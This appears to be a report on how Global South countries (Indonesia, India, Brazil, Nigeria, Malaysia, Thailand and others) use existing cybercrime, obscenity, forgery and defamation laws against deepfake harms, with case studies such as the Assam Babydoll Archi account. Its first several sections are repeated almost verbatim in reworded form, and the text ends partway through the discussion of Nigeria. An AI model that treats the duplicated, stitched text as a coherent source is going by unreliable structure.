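# How Indonesia, India, Brazil, Nigeria and other Global South countries regulate generative AI harms

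## Generative AI harms and the laws that can reach them

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio or video on request. It can make deepfakes, which are images, recordings or videos that realistically show a person saying or doing something they never said or did. Sexual deepfakes, cloned voices and fake political clips reached most countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America before those countries had AI laws. Police, courts and ministries there applied older laws on cybercrime, defamation, electronic transactions and online platforms, and from 2025 some governments began to add new rules.

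### The Assam case

In July 2025 police in Assam, a state in north-east India, arrested a 30-year-old mechanical engineer over an Instagram account named Babydoll Archi. Its 1.4 million followers thought it belonged to a real model. The account used the face of a homemaker who had no social media accounts and learned about it from the news. The lead investigator told the BBC for its article *Deepfake deception*, which gives the woman the pseudonym Sanchi, that the engineer was a former boyfriend who wanted revenge.

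The Pulitzer Center's *Desi Faces, Foreign Servers* (2026), an investigation by the news outlet Decode and the research organisation Tattle, gives the police account of how the arrested man worked, which no court has yet tried. He started with a face-swapping app and ten or twelve edited photographs. He then moved on to the commercial image generators Midjourney, OpenArt and Dzine, each with a base price of about $10 a month, and by 2023 he was posting video. Paying subscribers brought him about a million rupees (roughly $12,000) in the seven months before his arrest.

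India had no legal definition of synthetic media at the time, so the police opened the case under provisions on obscenity, forgery, criminal intimidation, defamation and sexual harassment. They later added identity theft, violation of privacy and the transmission of sexually explicit material. A conviction could bring ten years in prison. These existing offences were enough for the police to arrest a man quickly, after Meta, which owns Instagram, gave them the phone number and connection data behind the account. The arrest came one day after the family's complaint according to the BBC, and nine days after it according to Decode.

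The case then stalled. The police missed the sixty-day deadline for filing formal charges, so the engineer got bail on 11 September 2025. The forensic report on his devices was still outstanding in June 2026. Linktree, the service that had directed followers to the paid content, gave the police no information. In August 2025, while the engineer was still in custody, a Telegram channel using the woman's real name was sharing links to explicit videos.

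### Four harms and their scale

What happened to Sanchi is called non-consensual intimate imagery, which means sexual images, real or synthetic, made or shared without the consent of the person shown. The best numbers on it concern children. UNICEF's *Deepfake abuse is abuse* (2026) estimates that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had their images turned into sexually explicit deepfakes within one year. Interviewers surveyed about 1,000 internet users aged 12 to 17 in each country, and UNICEF scaled up the national percentages using population and internet-use data. The estimate doesn't represent the Global South. The countries listed in Arab News' *UNICEF warns of rise in sexual deepfakes of children* (2026) include Brazil, Mexico and Pakistan but also Serbia and Armenia, and leave out Indonesia, India and Nigeria.

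ECPAT, INTERPOL and UNICEF's *Disrupting Harm in Brazil* (2026) reports a national survey in which 3 per cent of the 993 young people who answered, about thirty, said that someone had used AI to make fake sexual images or videos of them in the past year. Scaled to the whole age group, that would be roughly half a million children, with a wide margin of error. The true number is probably higher, because children can report only what they know about, and Sanchi knew nothing until the account went viral. The data are also getting old. The surveys ended in early 2025, according to UNICEF Innocenti's *Snapshot of AI Usage and Concerns Among Children and Parents* (2026), and image tools have improved a great deal since.

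India has no official count of AI-made intimate imagery of adult women, at least at the central level. Decode asked three central bodies how many complaints they had received about AI-made intimate imagery, and all three replied that they had no information. One explained that complaints go straight to state police.

Impersonation fraud uses a copied face or voice to get money. *Southeast Asia’s scammers’ new disguise?* (Beltran, 2026) describes a man in Singapore who accepted a WhatsApp invitation to a private meeting and joined a Zoom call with a synthetic prime minister, a synthetic president and foreign dignitaries. A fake lawyer then contacted him, and he lost S$4.9 million (US$3.8 million). An Indonesian scheme took much smaller sums from each victim, using a deepfake of President Prabowo Subianto offering aid. People who answered paid an "administrative fee" of 250,000 to 1 million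 rupiah ($15 to $60), according to The Jakarta Post's *Victims swindled by scams using President Prabowo deepfakes* (2025). The suspect admitted to taking 65 million rupiah from about 100 people in 20 provinces, according to the Indonesian National Police's *Deep fake scammers with profit of IDR 65 million arrested*.

One victim in Singapore lost nearly a thousand times what the whole Indonesian scheme took in. Two cases can't establish total losses, but the gap matters for enforcement because police tend not to pursue small losses spread over many provinces. An officer in Assam's cybercrime unit, talking about loan-app blackmail, told Decode that when a case involves a 1,500-rupee loan and the accused is in another state, "we do not have the resources to pursue it".

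The harms also overlap in loan-app blackmail. In April 2025 another woman in Assam uploaded her photograph and identity card to a lending app. Within days she received threats with AI-generated nude images of herself, and when she refused to pay, the blackmailers sent the images to her contacts.

Defamation, a false statement that damages someone's reputation, comes to light through individual complaints. In a typical example, The Sentinel's *Assamese Singer Dipanwita Deka Files CID FIR Over Defamatory AI-Generated Image* describes a singer going to the police over a fake picture circulating on social media. National totals would be hard to compile from cases like hers. India's crime statistics bureau records a case with several offences only under the one with the most severe punishment, so it doesn't count defamation charges filed alongside charges that carry heavier penalties.

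Election deception is the use of synthetic media to mislead voters. Deepfakes became a prominent tool of misinformation in Indonesia's last presidential campaign, sometimes harming candidates and sometimes helping them, according to *Indonesians swindled by scams using president deepfakes*, an AFP report in Prothom Alo. In the UNICEF Innocenti survey of ten countries, 32 per cent of children and 36 per cent of parents were concerned about people using AI to spread false information. These figures don't measure how many voters saw or believed a deepfake.

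### Five points at which law can act

The obvious target for the law is the person who makes the content. Almost everyone would agree that making a fake to humiliate or defraud someone is blameworthy, and punishing it restricts free speech very little. But the maker can be hard to find. In Sanchi's case, the family did not know who ran the account, so their complaint named nobody, and the police got a name only because Instagram supplied one.

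People who share the content are easier to find and far more numerous. Police in the Assam case warned that even passing the images on could bring legal action (Deka, 2025). The Indonesian suspect was also a sharer. He had searched Instagram for Prabowo giveaway clips, downloaded them and reposted them with his own phone number.

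## Generative AI harms and the laws that can reach them

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio or video on request. It can make deepfakes, which are realistic images, recordings or videos of a person saying or doing something they never said or did. Sexual deepfakes, cloned voices and fake political clips appeared in most countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America before those countries had any AI law. Police, courts and ministries there applied older laws on cybercrime, defamation, electronic transactions and online platforms, and from 2025 some governments began to add new rules.

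### The Assam case

In July 2025 police in Assam, a state in north-east India, arrested a 30-year-old mechanical engineer over an Instagram account named Babydoll Archi. Its 1.4 million followers thought it belonged to a real model. The account's deepfakes used the face of a homemaker who had no social media accounts and learned about them from the news. The officer leading the investigation told the BBC that the engineer was a former boyfriend who wanted revenge. The BBC's report, *Deepfake deception*, gives the woman the pseudonym Sanchi.

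Pulitzer Center's *Desi Faces, Foreign Servers* (2026), an investigation by the news outlet Decode and the research organisation Tattle, gives the police account of how he worked. He started with a face-swapping app and ten or twelve edited photographs, moved on to three commercial image generators (Midjourney, OpenArt and Dzine, each with a base price of about $10 a month), and later also posted video. He earned about a million rupees, roughly $12,000, from subscribers in the seven months before his arrest. No court has yet tried these allegations.

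India had no legal definition of synthetic media at the time, so the police opened the case under provisions on obscenity, forgery, criminal intimidation, defamation and sexual harassment. They later added identity theft, violation of privacy and the transmission of sexually explicit material. A conviction could bring ten years in prison. The existing offences were enough for a quick arrest. Meta, which owns Instagram, helped the police trace the suspect through the phone number and connection data behind the account, and they arrested him one day after the family's complaint according to the BBC, or nine days after it according to Decode.

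The case then stalled. The police missed the sixty-day deadline to file formal charges, so the engineer got bail on 11 September 2025. In June 2026 the forensic report on his devices was still outstanding. Linktree, the service that had directed followers to the paid content, gave the police nothing. In August 2025, while he was in custody, a Telegram channel carrying the woman's real name was sharing links to explicit videos.

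### Four harms and their scale

What happened to Sanchi is non-consensual intimate imagery, meaning sexual images of a person, real or synthetic, that someone makes or shares without that person's consent. The best numbers on it concern children. UNICEF's *Deepfake abuse is abuse* (2026) estimates that within one year someone had turned images of at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries into sexually explicit deepfakes. Interviewers surveyed about 1,000 internet users aged 12 to 17 in each country, and UNICEF scaled up the national percentages using population and internet-use data. According to Arab News' *UNICEF warns of rise in sexual deepfakes of children* (2026), the countries include Brazil, Mexico and Pakistan but also Serbia and Armenia, and leave out Indonesia, India and Nigeria, so the estimate isn't a figure for the Global South.

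In Brazil, 3 per cent of 993 young internet users said that someone had used AI to make fake sexual images or videos of them in the past year, according to ECPAT, INTERPOL and UNICEF's *Disrupting Harm in Brazil* (2026). That is about 30 respondents. Scaled to the whole age group, it would be roughly half a million children, with a wide margin of error. The true number is probably higher, because children can report only what they know about, and Sanchi knew nothing until the account went viral. The data are also getting old. The surveys ended in early 2025, according to UNICEF Innocenti's *Snapshot of AI Usage and Concerns Among Children and Parents* (2026), and image tools have improved a great deal since then.

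India seems to have no central count of complaints about AI-made intimate imagery of adult women. Decode asked three national bodies how many complaints they had received about such imagery, and all three said they had no information. One explained that the system passes complaints straight to state police.

Impersonation fraud uses a copied face or voice to get money. *Southeast Asia’s scammers’ new disguise?* (Beltran, 2026) describes a man in Singapore who accepted a WhatsApp invitation to a private meeting and joined a Zoom call with a synthetic prime minister, a synthetic president and foreign dignitaries. A fake lawyer followed up, and the man lost S$4.9 million (US$3.8 million). An Indonesian scheme took smaller sums, using a deepfake of President Prabowo Subianto offering aid. People who responded paid an "administrative fee" of 250,000 to 1 million rupiah ($15 to $60), according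 to The Jakarta Post's *Victims swindled by scams using President Prabowo deepfakes* (2025). The suspect admitted to taking 65 million rupiah from about 100 people in 20 provinces, according to the Indonesian National Police's *Deep fake scammers with profit of IDR 65 million arrested*.

One victim in Singapore lost nearly a thousand times what the whole Indonesian scheme took in. Two cases can't establish total losses, but the gap matters for enforcement because police tend not to pursue small losses spread over many provinces. An officer in Assam's cybercrime unit, speaking about blackmail by loan apps, told Decode that his unit lacks the resources to pursue a case over a 1,500-rupee loan across state lines.

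These harms also overlap in loan-app blackmail. In April 2025 another woman from Assam uploaded her photograph and tax identity card to a lending app. Within days blackmailers were sending her threats with AI-made nude images of herself, and when she refused to pay, they sent a picture to her contacts.

Defamation, a false statement that damages someone's reputation, comes to light through individual complaints. The Sentinel's *Assamese Singer Dipanwita Deka Files CID FIR Over Defamatory AI-Generated Image*, for instance, reports that a singer went to the police over a fake picture circulating on social media. National totals would be hard to build from cases like hers. India's crime statistics bureau records a case with several offences only under the one with the most severe punishment, so it doesn't count a defamation charge filed alongside a more severely punished one.

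Election deception is the use of synthetic media to mislead voters. *Indonesians swindled by scams using president deepfakes*, published by Prothom Alo, reports that deepfakes became a prominent tool of misinformation during Indonesia's last presidential campaign, some of it harmful to candidates and some of it helpful. Across ten countries, 32 per cent of the children and 36 per cent of the parents in the UNICEF Innocenti study were concerned about people using AI to spread false information. These figures do not show how many voters saw or believed a fake.

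### Five points at which law can act

The obvious target is the person who makes the content. Almost everyone would agree that making a fake to humiliate or defraud someone is wrong, and punishing it does little harm to free speech. But the maker can be hard to find. Sanchi's family named nobody in their complaint because they did not know who ran the account, and the police got a name only because Instagram supplied one.

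People who share the content are easier to find and far more numerous. Police in the Assam case warned that even passing the images on could bring legal action (Deka, 2025). The Star's *Indian actress Rukmini Vasanth deepfake case* (2026) reports that police in the southern state of Karnataka opened a case against 29 accounts over AI-made bikini pictures. The Indonesian suspect was also a sharer. Police say he searched Instagram for Prabowo giveaway clips, downloaded them, and reposted them with a phone number attached. He knew what he was doing, but many sharers don't realize the content is fake, and others are mocking it or warning people about it. A law that treats all sharers alike will catch people who have done nothing wrong.

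The platform that hosts the content is an intermediary, a service that carries what others post. It can remove every copy it holds, which no police force can do, and it often knows who the user is. It also makes many mistakes. YouTube removed more than 2.8 million videos in India in the last quarter of 2025 for breaking its rules on nudity and sexual content, yet a Babydoll Archi channel stayed up for years until Decode asked about it. When a helpline reported a troll network posting fake nudes of women and teenage girls, Instagram at first replied that the content broke no rules.

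Regulators can also act on the company that supplies the tool. They can require a commercial image generator to refuse some requests and keep records, as several did after users of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, digitally undressed women en masse. This works less well for open-weight models, because anyone can download and run them without the maker's control, which leaves no service to regulate. Every video model that the Pulitzer Center investigators analysed was adapted from Wan, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Making such an adaptation takes only a small set of images and a personal computer.

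The last group consists of internet providers and the companies that sit between a website and its visitors. Of the 31 websites in the same investigation, 27 used Cloudflare, a delivery service that speeds up loading but also hides where the server is and who runs it. Michelle Ding, a computer scientist at Brown University, would extend this approach to payment processors. She argues that when individual undressing apps are closed, others replace them, and that the apps exist only because somebody processes the payments.

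### The legal instruments

Criminal law lets the state prosecute and imprison offenders, but it requires an identified suspect and evidence that holds up in court. Most complaints never get that far. In 2024, Indian police opened a formal case on 2.43 per cent of cybercrime complaints. Older laws can still cover some AI harms. Brazil's child-protection statute doesn't mention AI, as ECPAT, INTERPOL and UNICEF point out, but it punishes anyone who alters an image to simulate a child in sexual material, which includes doctoring a photograph with AI. It is less clear whether the statute covers an image that a model generates without altering a photograph. In January 2026, a bill to cover AI content expressly was still before Congress.

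In a civil suit, the injured person sues for money or a court order, usually on a lower standard of proof. The most important order here is the injunction, which requires someone to do something or stop doing it. A judge can grant one before trial and, in some countries, even against unidentified defendants. But victims have to pay for their own lawyers, so wealthy people such as film stars can use civil suits more easily than people who can't afford the fees.

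A takedown order is a binding instruction from a court or an authority to remove particular content. It covers the copies it lists, and someone can upload another within the hour. Blocking cuts a country's users off from a whole site, app or service, including its lawful material, generally because the state has told internet providers not to connect them. If an order names the IP address of a site behind a shared service like Cloudflare, it can also block unrelated sites at the same address. Anyone with a virtual private network can get around the block.

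A labelling duty requires toolmakers or platforms to identify synthetic media with a visible notice or provenance metadata (data attached to a file that records where it came from or how it was made). This could help against fraud and election fakes if the forgers use tools that comply, but it does very little against sexual deepfakes. The woman targeted by the loan-app blackmailers told counsellors that she felt deeply shamed even though people may have suspected the image was fake.

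Safe harbour protects an intermediary from liability for what users post, provided it meets set conditions. Without it, a platform with a billion posts could be sued over any of them. If a platform loses protection only when it disobeys a court, victims must wait for a ruling while harmful images spread. If it loses protection when it ignores a user's complaint, it has a strong incentive to delete whatever is reported, because wrongly refusing could lead to a lawsuit and wrongly deleting has almost no consequences for it. Politicians can use the same complaints process against videos they dislike.

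A general AI law covers AI systems as a whole rather than one harm or one kind of content. It can place duties on a toolmaker before anyone gets hurt, which none of the older instruments does well. To enforce it against a foreign company, a government still needs leverage, such as a local office, local revenue or a user base the company wants to keep. A toolmaker with none of these can serve the country from abroad without complying.

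### The countries

"Global South" is a loose political term for the countries of Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean and the developing parts of Asia and the Pacific. Most were colonies, and most are poorer than Europe or North America. The term includes India and Nigeria, which lie entirely north of the equator, and Singapore, which is rich. All ten countries in this history belong to the Group of 77, the bloc of developing countries at the United Nations.

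Most of the discussion covers Indonesia, India, Brazil and Nigeria, four of the world's seven most populous countries. Indonesia has relied on its electronic-transactions law and on blocking, India on injunctions and platform rules, Brazil on its highest courts, and Nigeria on its cybercrime law. Malaysia, the Philippines, Vietnam, Thailand, Singapore and Kenya are included where their approaches differ.

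Their legal systems differ, and it shows in who moves first. India, Nigeria, Kenya, Malaysia and Singapore inherited English common law, in which judges build doctrine case by case and can fashion a remedy that no statute mentions. Indonesia, Brazil, Thailand and Vietnam work mainly from codes, and the Philippines mixes the two. (This is a tendency and no more. In June 2025 it was Brazil's Supreme Court, not its Congress, that ruled that digital services have an active duty to protect children.)

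Protection of speech varies even more. India's constitution guarantees free speech subject to "reasonable restrictions" on grounds that include defamation and public order. A single article of Brazil's constitution protects expression, forbids anonymity and guarantees a person's honour and image. Vietnam is a one-party state whose constitution grants free speech only as the law provides. Most of the ten countries still punish defamation as a crime, but Kenya's High Court struck down that offence in 2017. A cybercrime provision that is modest in one country can therefore be dangerous in another.

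The remaining question is whether laws made for other purposes can reach these harms without punishing lawful speech. Meghna Bal, a lawyer who commented on Sanchi's case for the BBC, thought India already had enough laws for such cases, though perhaps not for the companies that make the tools. She also warned that deepfake laws can be used to suppress free speech.

A later case in Assam illustrates the risk. In October 2026, state police detained a local social-media official of the opposition Congress party over a photograph of the chief minister beside a woman (Prokerala, *Assam Police act against fake CM image circulation, Congress leader detained*, 2026). Police alleged that someone had manipulated the picture with AI, and the official was accused of sharing it.

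## Laws written before generative AI, 2000 to 2022

The offences that police used in the Assam cases predate image generators. India's Information Technology Act dates from 2000 and its defamation offence from 1860. Both can still cover a synthetic photograph because they describe a result (an obscene picture, an injured reputation) without specifying the tool used to produce it. This breadth also lets police use such laws against critics, a problem courts were dealing with well before the first deepfake case.

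### Where the statutes came from

Much of this law goes back to two international texts, and neither contains an offence of defamation or false news.

The older one is UNCITRAL's *Model Law on Electronic Commerce*, a template for national legislation that the UN Commission on International Trade Law adopted in 1996. It settles questions such as whether a contract made by email is binding. It applies to messages used in commercial activities and creates no crimes. The UN General Assembly recommended that all states consider it when they legislate, and the preamble to India's Act cites the resolution. UNCITRAL says one of the Model Law's founding principles is technological neutrality, meaning that rules should not depend on a particular technology, so that new inventions need no new law. Indonesia wrote that principle into Article 3 of its 2008 statute. The principle was meant for paperless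 trade, but it also explains how the statute can apply to software from 2023.

The other text is the Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2001), usually called the Budapest Convention. The Council is a European human rights organisation, but Canada, Japan, South Africa and the United States also took part in the negotiations, which ran from 1997 to 2001 according to the Council. Countries that join must punish hacking, interception, damage to data, computer-related fraud and computer-related forgery, which means creating inauthentic data meant to be treated as authentic "for legal purposes". The child abuse offences extend to "realistic images" of a minor, which covers AI output, although a country may opt out of that part. The negotiators left racist propaganda to a separate protocol, largely because the United States could not have punished it under its constitution.

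Only three of the ten countries in this history, Brazil, Nigeria and the Philippines, are among the 76 parties listed in the Council of Europe's *The Convention on Cybercrime (Budapest Convention, ETS No. 185) and its Protocols*. Other countries may use the convention as a model law. The Philippines copied the convention's forgery offence into its Cybercrime Prevention Act of 2012 and added online libel, an offence of its own. In 2014 its Supreme Court upheld the libel offence for the original author but struck down liability for people who only like or share the libel.

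The speech offences have a different origin, in telephone law. A British statute of 1935 made it a crime to send a grossly offensive, indecent, obscene or menacing message by phone. Versions of that wording appear in section 66A of India's Act, section 233 of Malaysia's Communications and Multimedia Act 1998 and section 24 of Nigeria's Cybercrimes Act 2015. The wording makes some sense for a call to one person who answers without knowing what is coming, but on a social network it applies to anything anyone posts publicly.

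Lawmakers put all this in one statute partly for convenience. Indonesia's law began as two university drafts, one on electronic transactions and one on the misuse of information technology, which the government merged. *Unintended Consequences* (Basuki, Mantong and colleagues, 2018) traces how a law aimed mainly at online business became the country's general law of cyberspace, with harmful social effects and a good deal of legal confusion. India broadened its law by amendment. Its Act of 2000 dealt mostly with digital signatures and electronic records, and Parliament added most of the offences that matter here in December 2008, a few weeks after the Mumbai terrorist attacks and with almost no debate.

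### What the offences require

Indonesia's most important provision for deepfakes is Article 35 of its *Electronic Information and Transactions Act* (2008). It punishes anyone who, knowingly and without authority, creates, alters or manipulates electronic information with the intent that it seem authentic. The maximum penalty is twelve years in prison and a fine of 12 billion rupiah (about $720,000). The offence resembles the Budapest forgery offence but lacks the words "for legal purposes". It therefore covers any convincing fake, not only documents such as contracts or bank records, and the prosecutor does not have to prove that anyone suffered loss or damage.

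The first paragraph of Article 27 punishes distributing content "against propriety", which in practice means obscenity, and the third punishes distributing insults or defamation. Both offences carried up to six years in prison in the 2008 version. Article 36 raised the maximum to twelve years when the act, including defamation, caused someone harm. Article 28 punishes false information, but only where it causes loss to consumers in electronic transactions, so prosecutors pursued political hoaxes under a 1946 law that allowed up to ten years in prison for deliberately causing public disorder with false news.

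Parliament has since softened the defamation offence, cutting the maximum sentence to four years in 2016 and two in 2024, according to the side-by-side text published by DPR RI, the Indonesian House of Representatives. The 2016 cut mattered because Indonesian police can generally hold a suspect before trial only if the offence carries five years or more. The 2024 version also added a public-interest defence and allowed prosecution only when the victim personally complains. None of these changes applied to Article 35, which remained in force when obscenity and defamation moved into a new Penal Code on 2 January 2026, the same day a further law began adjusting sentences for digital crimes. A prosecutor who treats a mocking deepfake of a politician as forgery instead of defamation can therefore avoid most of the reforms.

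India covers the same conduct with several narrower offences. Section 66C of the Information Technology Act punishes the dishonest use of another person's electronic signature, password or "any other unique identification feature", and section 66D punishes cheating by impersonating someone through a computer or phone. Section 66E covers capturing or publishing an image of a person's private parts without consent. All three offences carry up to three years in prison. Section 67 punishes publishing or transmitting obscene material, with up to three years for a first conviction, and section 67A allows up to five if the material shows a sexually explicit act. Section 67B, which covers material depicting children, also allows up to five years and is the only one of the obscenity provisions that punishes the act of creating an image.

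The Indian Penal Code added forgery, which since 2000 has included making a false electronic record in order to cause injury or commit fraud. Forgery meant to harm someone's reputation carried up to three years, and defamation up to two. (A new code replaced it in July 2024 and kept these offences largely as they were.)

Brazil relies on its Penal Code of 1940 rather than a single cyber statute for speech offences. The code has three offences against honour: falsely accusing someone of a crime, attributing to someone a fact that damages their reputation, and insulting their dignity. The gravest carries at most two years, but since 2021 sentences triple when the offence happens on a social network. In 2018 Congress added two sexual offences. Article 216-B punishes recording an intimate scene without the participants' permission with six months to one year, and gives the same penalty to anyone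 who makes a montage in a photograph, video or audio recording to place a person in a nude or sexual scene. Article 218-C punishes distributing sexual or nude images without the victim's consent with one to five years.

Nigeria's Cybercrimes Act 2015 follows the Budapest Convention more closely. Section 13 punishes anyone who accesses a computer and enters data that results in inauthentic data, intending people to act on it as genuine. The penalty is at least three years in prison, a fine of at least 7 million naira, or both. Section 14 covers fraud, including fraudulent messages that misstate facts and cause loss, and section 22 covers impersonating a person, living or dead, to gain an advantage or to harm that person. Section 24, the cyberstalking offence, was the broadest. It covered messages that were grossly offensive, pornographic, indecent, obscene or menacing. According to Chambers'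 *TMT 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, it also covered knowingly sending a false message for any of a long list of purposes, from causing danger and criminal intimidation to causing annoyance, insult and "needless anxiety". The maximum sentence was three years.

Section 233 of Malaysia's 1998 Act, as it stood in 2022, punished any online communication that was obscene, indecent, false, menacing or offensive, if the sender meant to annoy, abuse, threaten or harass someone. The maximum penalty was one year in prison and a fine of 50,000 ringgit.

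Among the countries in this report, only Thailand has an older law that describes a deepfake almost exactly. Section 16 of its Computer Crime Act of 2007, amended in 2017, makes it a crime to post an electronically created, edited or adapted picture of another person on a publicly accessible computer system, if the picture is likely to damage that person's reputation or expose them to hatred, contempt or humiliation. The maximum penalty is three years in prison, and the section exempts fair comment made in good faith. The drafters presumably had cut-and-paste photographs in mind. Section 14 covers false computer data more generally.

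### A cloned voice

Suppose a man copies half a minute of a woman's speech from her public videos and clones her voice with a commercial tool. He sends her mother a voice note asking for money for a hospital bill. The mother sends the money to a bank account that its owner has rented out to strangers.

The man himself is easy to charge everywhere. In Indonesia, Article 35 covers creating electronic information so that it seems authentic, and the term includes sound. It allows up to 12 years, compared with a maximum of four for ordinary fraud under the penal code of the time. Article 28 fits badly because the mother was not a consumer buying anything. In India, he cheated by personation under section 66D, and the penal code's general cheating offence allowed up to seven years. Nigerian prosecutors could use section 14, which has a five-year minimum, or section 22.

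In Brazil he committed fraud, which carries one to five years in prison. It is less certain that he faces the four to eight years that Congress set for electronic fraud in 2021. That offence requires the use of information that a victim or third party gave after being deceived through social media, a phone call or similar means. The mother handed over money, and a defence lawyer could argue that she gave no information.

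In Malaysia, section 233 hardly applies because the man meant to get money, not to annoy or harass. A prosecutor there would instead charge him with the ordinary offence of cheating, which carries up to ten years in prison. In Thailand, section 16 does not apply because a voice is not a picture, but section 14 covers dishonest false data and carries up to three years in prison when the target is one person.

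A voice could count as a "unique identification feature" under India's section 66C, since some banks identify customers by voice. But the phrase follows "electronic signature" and "password", and courts often read a general term in light of the specific ones before it, which would limit the section to things people use to log in. This matters to the daughter whose voice was copied, because she lost no money and nobody deceived her, so she isn't a victim of most of these offences. If section 66C covers voices, copying hers would be a wrong against her. Nigeria's section 22 makes it one where the impersonator meant to put her at a disadvantage.

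The account owner is probably not liable unless the police can prove he knew, or had reason to suspect, what the account was for. The company that made the cloning tool is not liable either, because it sells a general product and none of these six countries had a law in 2022 that required it to check whose voice a customer was copying.

### A fake nude

Suppose a 19-year-old student has ordinary photographs on Instagram. A classmate runs one through an undressing app and posts the result in a 40-member Telegram group without saying it's fake. Several members forward it.

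Obscenity law in Indonesia and India readily covers the posting of sexual deepfakes. Indonesia's Article 27 and India's section 67 apply to anyone who distributes indecent content, whether or not the body is real, and to anyone who knowingly forwards it. But obscenity is treated as a wrong against public morals, so the offence does not depend on the pictured woman's consent or suffering. The same provisions can therefore be used against a woman who shares the picture herself to show what someone did to her. Something close to this happened to Baiq Nuril, a school employee on the Indonesian island of Lombok who recorded her headmaster's lewd phone call. Indonesia's Supreme Court convicted her in 2018 of distributing indecent content and sentenced her to six months in prison. She stayed free only because the president granted her an amnesty the next year.

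The privacy offences should suit her case better, but their wording does not fit a generated image. India's section 66E presupposes a private part of an actual person and a setting in which she could expect not to be photographed, whereas the app photographed nobody and generated a body that belongs to no one. Indonesia's 2022 law on sexual violence has a similar gap, since it punishes recording or taking sexual pictures without the subject's consent. Forgery and defamation remain available in India, but they become harder to prove if the classmate captions the picture "fake". The same caption would weaken an Article 35 charge in Indonesia, because he could say that he never meant the picture to seem authentic, even though the caption would do very little to reduce her humiliation.

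Brazil's law comes closest to naming the offence. Article 216-B applies as soon as the classmate makes the montage, even if he shows it to nobody. "Montage" describes an undressing app's output well enough, because the app starts from a real photograph, but it fits less well when a model trained on her face generates a picture from a text prompt. Article 218-C, which covers forwarding, has a heavier sentence, but it refers to a photograph, video or other audiovisual record that contains a scene of nudity, and a court might decide that a scene that never took place cannot be recorded. The maker would then face a year at most, and the group members who forwarded the picture would face only the offences against honour.

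Nigeria's section 24 covers the posting because the picture is pornographic, whatever the poster intended. In Malaysia the picture is plainly obscene, but the prosecutor must also prove an intent to annoy, abuse, threaten or harass, and the classmate will say that he only wanted to make his friends laugh. Thailand's section 16 fits neatly, caption or no caption, because humiliation is enough. The difficulty there is the closed group, since the section requires a system that the public can reach. (Indonesia acquired a similar problem in 2024, when parliament added to the obscenity article the requirement that the content be meant for the public to know.)

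Only Indonesia's law exposes the app's developer to prosecution. Article 34 punishes with up to ten years in prison anyone who produces, sells or supplies software "designed or specifically developed" to facilitate the offences in Articles 27 to 33. The equivalent article of the Budapest Convention covers only tools for hacking and similar attacks on computers. The Indonesian list includes obscenity, which is in Article 27, so an app whose only function is to undress people appears to be such a tool. A general image generator does not appear to be one, and neither does a voice cloner sold simply for forging recordings, because forgery falls under Article 35, which is outside the list.

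The table shows the law for adults at the end of 2022. Prison terms are maximums unless the table gives a range or a minimum.

| Country | Cloned-voice scam | Fake nude | Most likely to escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | Satisfied: Art. 35, 12 years. Doubtful: Art. 28 | Satisfied: Art. 27, 6 years. Doubtful: Art. 35 if captioned as fake | Makers of general-purpose tools |
| India | Satisfied: s. 66D, 3 years; cheating, 7 years. Doubtful: s. 66C | Satisfied: s. 67, 3 years. Doubtful: ss. 66E and 67A | Someone who makes the image and shows nobody |
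| Brazil | Satisfied: fraud, 1 to 5 years. Doubtful: electronic fraud, 4 to 8 years | Satisfied: Art. 216-B, 6 months to 1 year. Doubtful: Art. 218-C | People who forward the image |
| Nigeria | Satisfied: s. 14, at least 5 years; s. 22, 5 years | Satisfied: s. 24, 3 years. Doubtful: s. 13 | Someone who makes the image and sends it to nobody |
| Malaysia | Satisfied: cheating, 10 years. Doubtful: s. 233 | Doubtful: s. 233, 1 year, depending on intent | People who share it as a joke |
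| Thailand | Satisfied: s. 14, 3 years. Not satisfied: s. 16 | Satisfied if public: s. 16, 3 years | Members of closed groups |

Older laws cover fraud nearly everywhere because deception for money was a crime long before computers. They cover AI-generated sexual images mostly by accident, through offences that protect decency.

### Section 66A and the Shreya Singhal judgment

Among other things, Section 66A of India's Act made it a crime to send by computer or phone anything "grossly offensive" or menacing, or information the sender knew to be false in order to annoy, inconvenience or insult. Offenders faced up to three years in prison, and police could arrest suspects without a warrant. In April 2012 police in Kolkata arrested a chemistry professor, Ambikesh Mahapatra, for forwarding a joke collage of photographs of West Bengal's chief minister. A court cleared him in 2023. In November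 2012 police near Mumbai arrested two young women after one complained on Facebook about the city shutting down for a politician's funeral and the other liked the post. Shreya Singhal, a law student, then petitioned the Supreme Court.

The court struck down section 66A in March 2015. India's constitution allows restrictions on speech only on listed grounds such as public order, defamation, decency and incitement to an offence, and the judges found that the section fit none of them. A message can annoy thousands of people without disturbing public order or injuring anyone's reputation, as defamation requires, and it can be grossly offensive without being obscene. The judges held that the state must tolerate discussion and advocacy, however unpopular the cause, but may punish incitement, and that section 66A did not distinguish between them. They also found the wording so vague that neither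 a citizen nor a police officer could tell what counted as a crime.

The government's lawyer argued that the internet reaches so many people so quickly that the state needs more latitude there than with newspapers, and promised that officials would apply the section reasonably. The court accepted that Parliament may create special offences for the internet. It gave no weight to the promise because the promise would not bind a later government.

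The same judgment also limited when platforms can be held liable for users' content. Under section 79 of the Act, an intermediary loses its safe harbour if it has "actual knowledge" of unlawful content and fails to remove it quickly. Read literally, the section could treat any user's complaint as actual knowledge. The court held that only a court order or a government notification counts, and only for content that falls within the constitution's listed grounds. Otherwise companies like Google and Facebook would have to decide which of millions of demands were legitimate. The ruling protected lawful speech, but it meant that the student in the example would need a judge or an official to act for her. Rules issued in 2021 required platforms to remove nudity and morphed images within 24 hours of a complaint, which began the takedown system that India extended in 2026.

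Police kept using the section for years after the court struck it down. The People's Union for Civil Liberties, an Indian rights group, told the Supreme Court in 2021 that 745 cases under the section were still pending in 11 states. In October 2022 the court ordered the states to drop them.

### Nigeria's section 24 and the ECOWAS Court

Nigeria enacted section 24 in May 2015, two months after the Indian judgment, with much the same list of forbidden purposes. According to Chambers, police have used it against people who share false information on social media. They have also used it against reporters. In August 2022 they arrested Agba Jalingo, publisher of the news site CrossRiverWatch, over a report that a state governor's sister-in-law had paid someone to sit her law exams. Avocats Sans Frontières France's *The State of Digital Rights in Nigeria* (2026) lists misuse of the Act by state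 actors among its main findings and recommends that the executive stop using it against journalists.

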